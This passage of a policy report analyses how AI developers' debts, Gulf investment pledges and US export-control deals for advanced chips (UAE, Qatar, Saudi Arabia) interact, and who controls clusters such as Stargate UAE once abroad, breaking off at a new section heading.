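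Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, also says that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. Anthropic has the larger commitments, so this fits the theory that debts discourage caution, but a comparison of two companies with different models and different accidents cannot establish it.

### The postponed listing and the smaller round

OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027 at the earliest, and says it did so to focus on safety. That is believable, because having to report quarterly to public shareholders would make a long halt harder to explain. But the company had another reason to wait, since a prospectus would have exposed accounts that some investors already found opaque.

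OpenAI later cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, but the timing suggests that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was not the reason. According to Stanciuc's account, OpenAI was still asking for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion a week after it shelved the model. It reduced the target only after AI shares fell in October, and the investors who held back mostly complained about its accounts and spending. Some may privately have disliked or liked the delay, but none is publicly known to have made an investment depend on releasing the model sooner.

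### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. The Bank expects the large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reported about $450 billion of AI debt by the start of October, which presumably includes other borrowers such as chip makers and data-centre operators.

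The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the system is now more likely to spread. Some of the opacity comes from project companies, because a technology company's own balance sheet may not show the leases and guarantees that support them. According to Dow Jones, the Bank estimates that the large technology companies' debts and commitments of this kind now exceed $4 trillion.

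SoftBank and OpenAI are an example of circular finance. SoftBank buys OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI will pay rent to SB Energy, SoftBank's energy company. If OpenAI failed, SoftBank would lose both its investment and its tenant, and SB Energy's lenders might not be repaid. MGX would lose money on its shares in three developers and could also lose money on Stargate and Aligned.

The Bank is concerned about financial stability and does not argue that borrowing makes developers reckless. But Dow Jones quotes its warning that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A six-month halt by every frontier developer would probably lower those expectations. A single developer can halt a model and rent out its machines, but if all of them halted together, few customers would be left to rent them. A government considering such a halt would have to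 weigh the danger of the models against losses for banks, insurers and pension funds. The critics' best argument against debt finance is that it makes a general slowdown expensive even if each company can afford a short one of its own.

### The prospect of a rescue

Lenders who expect the government to rescue them have less reason to check whether a tenant can pay, or whether its models could cause an accident. A federal loan guarantee would amount to a rescue agreed in advance. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for chip financing, then said the company was not seeking one. Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

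Interest rates suggest that lenders are not counting on a government bailout. Those who finance Anthropic's chips charge noticeably more on the part of the loan that Broadcom does not guarantee. The lenders of that part are also paid last, which could explain some of the difference, but they would hardly ask for so much extra if they thought Washington would cover their losses. Governments may also be less able to help than in 2008. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt reduces their capacity to respond to future shocks.

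A promise of no bailouts is easiest to keep when one company fails for ordinary reasons, because rivals can take over its data centres and customers. It would be much harder to keep if an accident forced several developers to shut down at once and left their lenders unpaid. Lenders can therefore expect to bear the cost when a single developer fails and stops paying rent, but they have some reason to hope for public money after the largest accidents, which society most needs them to worry about.

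## Does investment buy access to chips?

A data centre in the Gulf cannot get advanced chips with money alone. American companies design almost all the leading AI chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which countries may receive them and on what terms. Few lenders would finance a cluster in Abu Dhabi without its approval. In the same two years that Washington relaxed its controls, Gulf governments promised to invest enormous sums in the United States. If the promises caused the relaxation, investors in AI are also helping to decide who may own the chips.

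### From caps to country deals

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Japan and Britain, were exempt from the limits on chip purchases, while adversaries such as China and Russia could not buy the chips at all. The other countries, about 120, received caps. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts each country's cap at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s in total from 2025 to 2027.

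According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, a country in the middle group could double its cap by making security promises in an agreement with the United States. A company such as G42 could get a much larger increase if it accepted verifiable security measures and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights, such as through mass surveillance. Investing in American data centres earned no extra chips.

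The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but neither had appeared by July 2026, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS instead stopped enforcing most of the rule and went back to older controls, which required licences for exports to several dozen countries, including all the Gulf states.

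The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that the administration might replace general rules with separate deals between governments, using chips as leverage in wider negotiations. Within days, Trump was making such deals. In Abu Dhabi he announced the five-gigawatt campus and $200 billion of commercial agreements. The agreements brought the Gulf total to more than $2 trillion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* notes that the official statements did not specify any chips. The figure of 500,000 chips a year came from press reports, and Semafor described the arrangement as preliminary.

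Licences followed slowly, and American companies operating in the UAE received the first ones by October. On 19 November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then its most advanced. A GB300 does at least twice the work of an H100, so each company could buy more computing power than the diffusion rule's basic cap had allowed its whole country over three years. G42's allowance was still only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the May plan had reportedly set aside for it.

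In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce justified the approvals by the need for American dominance in AI and made them conditional on security and reporting requirements. It did not mention investment. That day, the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba, mentioned the approval alongside Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories. The timing also suited diplomacy, since the announcement coincided with a visit by the Saudi crown prince, as Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) reported. The first Nvidia chips under the partnership had reached the UAE by May 2026, a year after the agreement, according to the UAE Embassy.

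| Date | Decision | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | About 50,000 H100s per middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 |
| May 2025 | US-UAE agreement | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year |
| October 2025 | Licences for American companies in the UAE | Enough to match planned Emirati investment |
| November 2025 | Licences for G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| July 2026 | UAE rule | No fixed limit for approved buyers |
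| November 2026 | Agreement with Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that it restricts over missiles and over chemical and biological weapons, and into a group of close partners. That change alone would have ended the chip licence requirement for the whole country, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of buyers.

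The list covers the Emirati government and its armed forces, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. The government's exemption does not extend to state-owned Emirati companies. Any other company in the UAE can apply, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. MGX was promised favourable review but did not get an exemption.

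BIS still requires licences for the UAE's other buyers under text that the diffusion rule added to the regulations. The administration is therefore enforcing part of a rule it said it had withdrawn, against one of its closest Gulf partners.

BIS expects the change to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. The benefit to buyers is much larger, because a licence could take months and officials could refuse it. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, experts thought the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

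The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the Commerce Department's reasons. It begins with decades of cooperation against Iran, then cites the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American war with Iran. It turns next to trade and investment, and credits the UAE with more than $1 trillion of direct investment in the American economy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's shorter press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also puts the military reasons first. It mentions money only near the end, where the UAE reaffirms its promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones.

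The trillion-dollar figure is hard to believe. Direct investment normally means owning at least a tenth of a foreign business, and Japan, the largest direct investor in the United States, has about $800 billion there, according to US government statistics. The Emirati total probably includes ordinary holdings of shares and bonds, or part of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged but not yet spent. If it includes pledges, Commerce gave the UAE credit for money that may never arrive.

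### The agreement with Qatar

On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). The other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. QAI's allowance is nearly three times what G42 received in its first approval.

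Commerce says the chips are worth tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so a sale of $20 billion to $30 billion would equip two-thirds of a gigawatt to a full gigawatt. That is large for Qatar but much smaller than the campus planned for Abu Dhabi.

The Commerce Department gives economic reasons first for this deal, citing Trump's May 2025 agreement on an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion and an American trade surplus with Qatar of $2.4 billion in 2025. It mentions security cooperation only in passing, although Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. The $1.2 trillion is more than five times Qatar's annual output, and only part of it is direct investment. Like the Emirati figure, it is better read as an ambition than as money Qatar has paid.

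### Do big investors get more chips?

If investment buys chips, the largest investors should get the best terms, and among the three Gulf states they do. Subtracting the Emirati and Qatari deals from the White House's Gulf total leaves about $600 billion for Saudi Arabia, the smallest pledge of the three. Saudi Arabia's Humain also has the smallest allowance, at 35,000 chips, though that was a first instalment from 2025 and is not quite comparable with Qatar's three-year total.

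The pattern breaks down outside the Gulf.

| Country | Money | Military ties | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | $1.4 trillion pledged over ten years | Major Defense Partner; helped in the Iran war | No licence for approved buyers |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion partnership | Hosts a major American air base | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | About $600 billion pledged in May 2025 | Defence agreement, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 in the first approval |
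| Japan | About $800 billion already invested | Treaty ally | No licence needed |
| Israel | No comparable pledge | Close military partner | No licence needed; over 200,000 planned by 2030 |

Japan invests more in American industry than any other country, but it gets chips freely because it is an ally. Switzerland is also among the largest investors, but the diffusion rule capped its chip imports because it was not among the 18 exempt allies. Israel has made no pledge on the scale of the Gulf states', yet Nvidia said in late November 2026 that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 Nvidia chips there by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Even a country that needs licences can get them without promising a large investment. Armenia has made no comparable pledge, but an American start-up called Firebird obtained a licence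 in late 2025 to ship Nvidia chips there.

Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet but has little money. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists it among the countries that needed licences before the diffusion rule, and the July 2026 rule upgraded only the UAE. Bahrain is not publicly known to have a chip agreement like its neighbours'. This is weak evidence that money matters, because Bahrain's economy is less than a tenth the size of the UAE's and it may never have asked for many chips.

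Wealth could explain much of the Gulf pattern even if no one traded investment for chips. Few governments can spend tens of billions of dollars on chips, and those that can probably also have money to invest abroad. An administration that wanted to sell as many American chips as possible would license rich customers whether or not they offered investment in return. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, points to the revenue that the UAE rule could bring American technology companies.

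### What the timing suggests

The order of events in the UAE suggests that neither formal military status nor an investment pledge was enough to secure unrestricted access to chips. The country became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, but four months later the diffusion rule capped its chips like those of every other country in the middle group. By May 2025 the UAE had also pledged its $1.4 trillion, but its companies still needed a licence for every shipment for more than a year afterwards.

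The war with Iran came between the case-by-case licences and the standing exemption. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war began. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. India had made no investment pledge like theirs. The Emiratis seem to have thought a military argument would work better than a financial one. The rule's text suggests they were right, or at least that officials found the military reason easier to publish.

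Investment had a clearer effect in 2025. The US government held back the first licences for American companies in the UAE for about five months, until the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching sum. This is the best evidence of a direct exchange of investment for chips, and it affected when the chips would arrive as much as whether they would. The July announcement kept the matching promise. Investment probably gave the Gulf governments a place in the negotiations and became a condition of the first deal, while the war turned the UAE's separate licences into a lasting exemption.

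MGX's position fits this reading, because the fund is the UAE's main investor in American AI but received less than G42, which builds and runs data centres. Still, it is strange for an investment fund to appear in a chip rule. MGX might need chips for data centres it partly owns, in which case its inclusion is ordinary business. The department did not explain the inclusion, so the public cannot tell whether MGX earned the promise by investing.

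### Who lobbies, and what Congress can do

When a government ties chip exports to investment, more people have a reason to oppose tighter controls. If Washington stopped G42's shipments, the UAE could delay the American data centres it has promised to finance. Nvidia would lose sales, and OpenAI might lose a site that it expects to serve much of Asia and Africa, so both companies would have reason to object even if the UAE did not ask them to.

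Other governments may ask for the same terms. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, described the first G42 and Humain approvals as "Compute Diplomacy" and a regulatory precedent. In March 2026 the administration considered making the exchange of investment for chips a general policy. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* reports a draft under which countries wanting more than 200,000 chips might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. The diffusion rule had rewarded only security promises, while the draft would have let countries offer money instead. Poorer countries would have had to rely on guarantees. Covington found that no general replacement for the diffusion rule was in force that July.

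Anthropic lobbied on the other side. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department two weeks before officials dropped the rule, urged the department to preserve and strengthen the caps, mainly to limit China's access to chips and stop smuggling. The caps would also have restricted the UAE and Qatar, and less than three months later Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from both. No public evidence shows that this investment has softened Anthropic's views on export controls, but the company now has shareholders who would lose from the policy it recommended.

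Despite having those shareholders, Anthropic is not on the list of eight American companies that can receive chips in the UAE without licences. It may not have asked to be included, since it has announced no large site there. OpenAI and xAI, the other two developers in which MGX invested, are on the list, and both had announced plans to build or use data centres in the region. The list seems to match companies' building plans more closely than MGX's portfolio.

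Congress has little formal say over these deals. The president must notify Congress of large arms sales, which it can vote to block, but no such procedure covers chip exports. BIS issued the UAE rule without asking for public comment, as the 2018 export-control law allows. Warren and other Senate Democrats responded by calling for hearings into whether Emirati investment in a Trump family business had influenced policy. The report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* found no evidence of such influence in the rule itself, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest.

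Other critics accepted the military argument but doubted that it settled the matter. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that help against Iran did not necessarily show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. His objection applies equally to investment, because officials can learn very little about who will use the computers from a country's willingness to pay or to fight alongside the United States.

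The best-known bills in Congress deal with China instead. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block advanced chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. Adding Gulf countries to the bill's list would be enough to extend that procedure to them. Democrats could propose this in the new Congress, though Trump could veto it.

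### The controls on China

The UAE exemption left the controls aimed at China in place. A seller still needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, even if the chips stay in Abu Dhabi. BIS also warned in May 2025 that a seller may need a licence if it knows the buyer will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese organisations with military-intelligence or weapons uses. That warning depends on what the seller knows, and it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that trains an ordinary commercial model on rented machines. This gap predates the exemption but matters more as the Gulf gets more chips.

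In January 2026, Trump allowed certain advanced chips to go to China on payment of a 25 per cent charge, according to *Trump formalizes AI chip export deal with 25% tax on China sales* (Çelebi, 2026). The government collects the charge as a duty on chips made abroad that pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers. Officials can argue that investment from the Gulf accompanies a friendship, but they cannot say that about China, whose military ambitions are the reason for the controls.

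The charge makes the controls harder to defend abroad, even if its defenders are right that Chinese buyers get older chips than Gulf buyers do and that a fee is better than giving the access away. Washington has asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling certain chip-making machines to China. Both governments could reasonably ask why their companies should give up sales while the United States collects a share of its own companies' sales. Chips also get past the controls without any payment. Rainey (2026) notes in *Trump Defends Data Centers* that Nvidia processors had recently turned up in China despite a ban on selling them there.

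### The threatened tax

On 20 November 2026, three days before the Qatar announcement, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres in other countries, saying that "China will take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave one example, a planned site in Finland, and said his administration would not allow it. He did not name the company, but Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, notes that Google had announced €13 billion of investment in Finnish data centres in September.

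The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the press conference, but none of its releases that day contained a policy, and no measure had followed by early December. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise chips for Qatar, two-thirds of them for data centres run by American companies, the kind of project that Trump had said he would tax. He may have meant only sites that replace American ones, he may not have known about the Qatar deal, or he may have wanted a bargaining position and never intended a tax.

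Only Congress can pass a new tax, and a Democratic Congress has little reason to give Trump this one. He could try to copy the duty on chips for China. On Epoch AI's figures, a 25 per cent duty on the hardware for a one-gigawatt site would cost $7.5 billion and raise the total price by about a fifth. That equals almost ten years of savings from cheap Gulf electricity, even compared with German prices. But the duty applies only to chips that pass through the United States, and BIS can most easily require that route when a buyer needs a licence. Buyers in Finland, the only country Trump named, do not need one, so the duty would work worst there.

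The Gulf states have more reason to worry, particularly about G42. G42 must become an American company by 6 April 2027 to keep its exemption without applying again, and Emirati officials have indicated that it will. Abu Dhabi's main builder of data centres would then be an American company building abroad, which Trump has threatened to tax. The UAE's best argument for an exception would be that it has already promised to pay for an equal amount of building in the United States.

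## Who controls the computers once they are abroad?

If G42 becomes an American company by April 2027, American courts and officials will have power over its managers, but its machines will still be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government runs the police and the power grid. The largest site there is the UAE-US AI Campus. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies.

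### Stargate UAE in December 2026

Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is constructing the buildings. According to Converge Digest, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco will provide the network and its security. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects the finished cluster to be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Less is public about who owns the chips. Oracle owns those at Stargate's New Mexico site. In Abu Dhabi, an American owner would have a stronger legal claim to remove the machines than a customer renting them from G42.

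The cluster is not working yet. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, promised in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). By June the target was the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that Khazna had completed the two buildings for those 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only then starting commissioning, the testing before regular use.

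The first phase is therefore at least two months late, a modest delay for a construction site in a war. The 200 megawatts match the plan for 2026 in Al Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), but are only 4 per cent of the full five gigawatts.

### Who can do what

Five parties could interfere with the cluster. Some of their powers work within a day and others take months.

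| Who | Within a day | Over months |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE government (host state) | Cut the power, enter the site, seize the machines | Withhold permits, raise the price of electricity |
| G42 (builder and landlord) | Lock out a tenant's staff, stop the cooling | Refuse to build the next phase |
| OpenAI and Oracle (operators) | Cut off a customer, erase the models, shut the cluster down remotely | Move their work to another country |
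| Nvidia and Cisco (suppliers) | Stop technical support | Withhold spare parts, software updates and newer chips |
| The US government (home state) | Order American companies to stop work there, impose sanctions | Let G42's exemption lapse, refuse new licences |

The UAE has the most direct power, because its officials can reach the machines. G42 would be unlikely to resist them, since Sheikh Tahnoon controls the company and is also the national security adviser. The government could also put pressure on a tenant without seizing anything, by cutting its electricity. At full size the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If electricity ran short in August, the government could plausibly say it had to cut the data centre's supply to keep air conditioning running.

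The UAE would gain only limited value from seizing the cluster. OpenAI could erase its models remotely if the network still worked during the seizure, but the UAE could still use the chips to run open models. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, so it could not turn them off remotely. It could refuse to repair or update them, and the cluster would then deteriorate over several years.

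The US government can act fastest against American companies. An order like the one that took Anthropic's two newest models offline in June 2026 would work on OpenAI in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. The US government has also set a deadline for G42, but under the July rule in the Federal Register, only the exemptions of G42 and its subsidiary Core42 expire in April 2027. The Emirati government and its armed forces can import advanced chips without a licence, with no end date. OpenAI could refuse to help with surveillance on a cluster it operates, but it could not stop a ministry from doing the same work on its own machines. BIS could withdraw the Emirati government's exemption too, but that would cause an open quarrel with a defence partner.

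### The security conditions

American agreements with Gulf governments are meant to limit what hosts and operators can do with the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's November 2026 deal with Qatar, which the department says resembles earlier ones in the region, limits physical and remote access to the machines and requires operators to check who their customers are. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security is to monitor compliance continuously.

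G42 calls its own set of controls the Regulated Technology Environment. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, it includes staff screening, controls on physical entry and logins, and continuous monitoring. UAE Perspectives, a website that promotes the partnership, also lists regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments.

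| Condition | How it could fail | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access limits | Staff remove chips and report them as broken | A surprise count against delivery records |
| Remote access limits | An outsider uses a stolen login, or a customer resells its time | Logs of unusual connections, if nobody has altered them |
| Customer identity checks | A Chinese company rents through a front company elsewhere | Ownership and payment records, or a tiny firm with an enormous bill |
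| Monitoring by BIS | Too few officials, or officials who do not want to embarrass a partner | Outside auditors, whistleblowers, questions from Congress |

Customer identity is probably the weakest of the four. An inspector can see that a rack is missing, but a front company looks like any other customer until somebody traces its owners. Operators and their customers do most of the checking. The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes them as being on the "front lines of national security laws". An operator that reports a suspicious customer stands to lose that customer's rent.

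G42 has offered to go further by keeping a continuous record, which it calls a Common Operating Picture, of where each American chip is, who controls it and what it is authorised for. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a House committee in February 2026 that the company would use "cryptographic tracking", according to The National (2026). He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using the clusters improperly.

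In a typical tracking scheme, each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with the key, which proves that the reply came from that chip. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a two-millisecond round trip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. A chip in western China, more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would take at least 20 milliseconds to reply to a server there. The scheme would catch a smuggled chip, or at least one that stopped replying. It would not catch a Chinese engineer using a chip still in Abu Dhabi, so the customer checks would still matter.

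Helberg told Congress that G42 had agreed to build this system. When officials from both countries met a month later, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to a State Department statement (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). In the same statement, the department praised the Regulated Technology Environment, which both governments regard as a "gold-standard framework" (The National, 2026).

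The July exemption weakened the legal basis for these conditions. A licence can carry terms, and the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain were conditional on the companies meeting security and reporting requirements. The July rule sets no terms for physical access, remote access or tracking, and does not mention either of G42's systems. Any such terms now seem to rest on the May 2025 agreement between the governments and on G42's own promises. BIS can still enforce them informally, because G42 wants to keep its exemption after April.

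Microsoft provides another check. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and received a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft has reason to monitor G42, but as its business partner it also has reason not to press any problems it finds.

### Chips that reach China

The best-documented cases of diversion to China happened before the chips reached a data centre. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a Texas-based network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Nobody knows how typical this was. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle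 estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be four times G42's first allowance, though the chips were older types.

No publicly known case involves chips leaving a G42 data centre for China. This is somewhat reassuring, but G42 has had large numbers of the newest chips only since 2026, and renting a chip creates no customs record.

Some Chinese purchases may have exploited confusion about the rules. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, American officials worried that Chinese companies were buying servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, TNW reports. BIS issued guidance a year later. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, sales to Chinese-owned buyers abroad had required a licence since November 2023, so any exporter who took the 2025 announcement to mean that no licence was needed, and sold without one, had been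 breaking the law for a year.

BIS has limited means to find such sales. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities. But in July 2026 the agency's chief called its enforcement understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). G42 received its exemption the same month, ending about 50 licence applications a year, each of which gave an official a chance to ask who would use the goods. Supporters can answer that the exemption freed staff to chase smugglers instead of processing paperwork from known buyers, which would be a good argument if BIS had moved them to that work.

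By November, increased scrutiny of smuggling had led Nvidia to form a board committee on national security and export controls. *Trump talks export controls, Nvidia on historic trip to the Far East* (Mack, 2026) reports that Trump backed the move. Nvidia knows its distributors better than any government does, but it earns the same from a smuggled chip as from a legal one, at least until prosecutors investigate.

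### Who gains leverage as the chips arrive?

Supporters of the Gulf deals think the United States keeps its leverage over the host countries because it controls the next shipment of chips. A cluster loses value quickly. If a leading developer's computing power triples every year, as OpenAI's compute spending does, a host that receives no new chips will see its computing power relative to that developer's fall to a third of its former level after one year and a ninth after two. No Gulf government could make up the difference with chips from China, which is short of advanced chips itself.

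G42's behaviour fits this view. It removed Huawei's equipment, then agreed to let Washington monitor its clusters. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 would be unlikely to consider a sale to satisfy its suppliers if it had the upper hand. TNW concludes that each concession secured only temporary permission.

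Critics answer that installed chips move bargaining power to the host country. The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern in mining and oil, which he called the "obsolescing bargain", in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. A foreign company can ask for good terms before it invests, because the host wants its money. Once it has dug a mine or drilled a well, it cannot take the investment home, and the host can demand a better deal. Saudi Arabia, for example, gradually bought out the American owners of the oil company Aramco and had full control by 1980.

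Vernon's argument applies better to buildings and power plants than to chips. An oil well kept producing after the Americans left, but a five-year-old chip is a poor substitute for a new one. A host country that nationalised a cluster would also lose its suppliers in the industry where it most needs them.

The critics have a stronger case about pressure that stops short of seizure. Once OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people from Abu Dhabi, cutting off the site would hurt an American company and its customers as well as the Emiratis, so officials in Washington would hesitate to do it, and the UAE would know that. The host could also do harm without new chips, because a government can monitor its citizens with last year's model. The stock of chips is also growing fast. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee quotes an estimate that the end of the diffusion rule would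 let the UAE receive three or four times as many chips as before.

Neither view has been tested much so far, because G42 made its concessions before the first 200 megawatts were running. A better test will come on 6 April 2027. If G42 is still Emirati and Washington lets the exemption lapse, supply is the stronger lever. If Washington extends it because too many American companies by then depend on the campus, the critics will have been right about which way leverage was shifting.

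American ownership would make it easier for Washington to punish managers who broke the rules, and harder for a tenant to hide behind Emirati secrecy. But it would not settle who controls the computers, because Emirati police would still guard the site, and American ownership did not protect the oil companies Vernon described from their host governments.

### What the war did

The Iran war showed that a third country can cut off everyone's access to the computers. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. On 1 March 2026 something hit an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire. According to the company's notice in 404 Media, the fire department cut the power, including the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on. This was a sensible precaution, but it also showed that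 local authorities had the final say over the site.

Drones struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE directly and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and further damage from the water used on the fires (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies normally spread each region over several separate data centres, or availability zones, so that one can take over if another fails. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the attack disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed.

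At the end of April, Amazon's cloud regions in the UAE and Bahrain still could not support customers' applications, and the company had suspended billing there, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In September Amazon gave up on part of them. It could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Unlike these ordinary cloud sites, a single frontier cluster has no second zone to take over from it.

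Stargate UAE escaped damage, but Iran's armed forces published a video in April that showed its location and named it as a possible target. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, describes how officials are redesigning the campus. The first phase will go ahead with extra protection. The other four gigawatts will probably go to several sites around the country, some underground, with interceptors and jamming equipment against drones. Officials are also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

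Dispersing the computers would protect them from Iran but make them harder to inspect. An officer who could visit one campus in a day would have to travel between half a dozen sites. Satellite images, which researchers use to follow construction elsewhere, cannot show much of what is inside a mountain.

The war also affects the cost of a Gulf site. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so an owner has to buy separate cover, get a government guarantee or bear the loss itself. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. At an illustrative rate of 1 per cent a year, war cover would cost $300 million annually. Based on figures in Energy Connects, cheap Gulf power saves a one-gigawatt site about $770 million a year compared with Germany, so the premium would use up about two-fifths of the saving. Lenders normally insist on insurance, so insurers could decide whether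 some of the later sites get built.

### Training models or serving users

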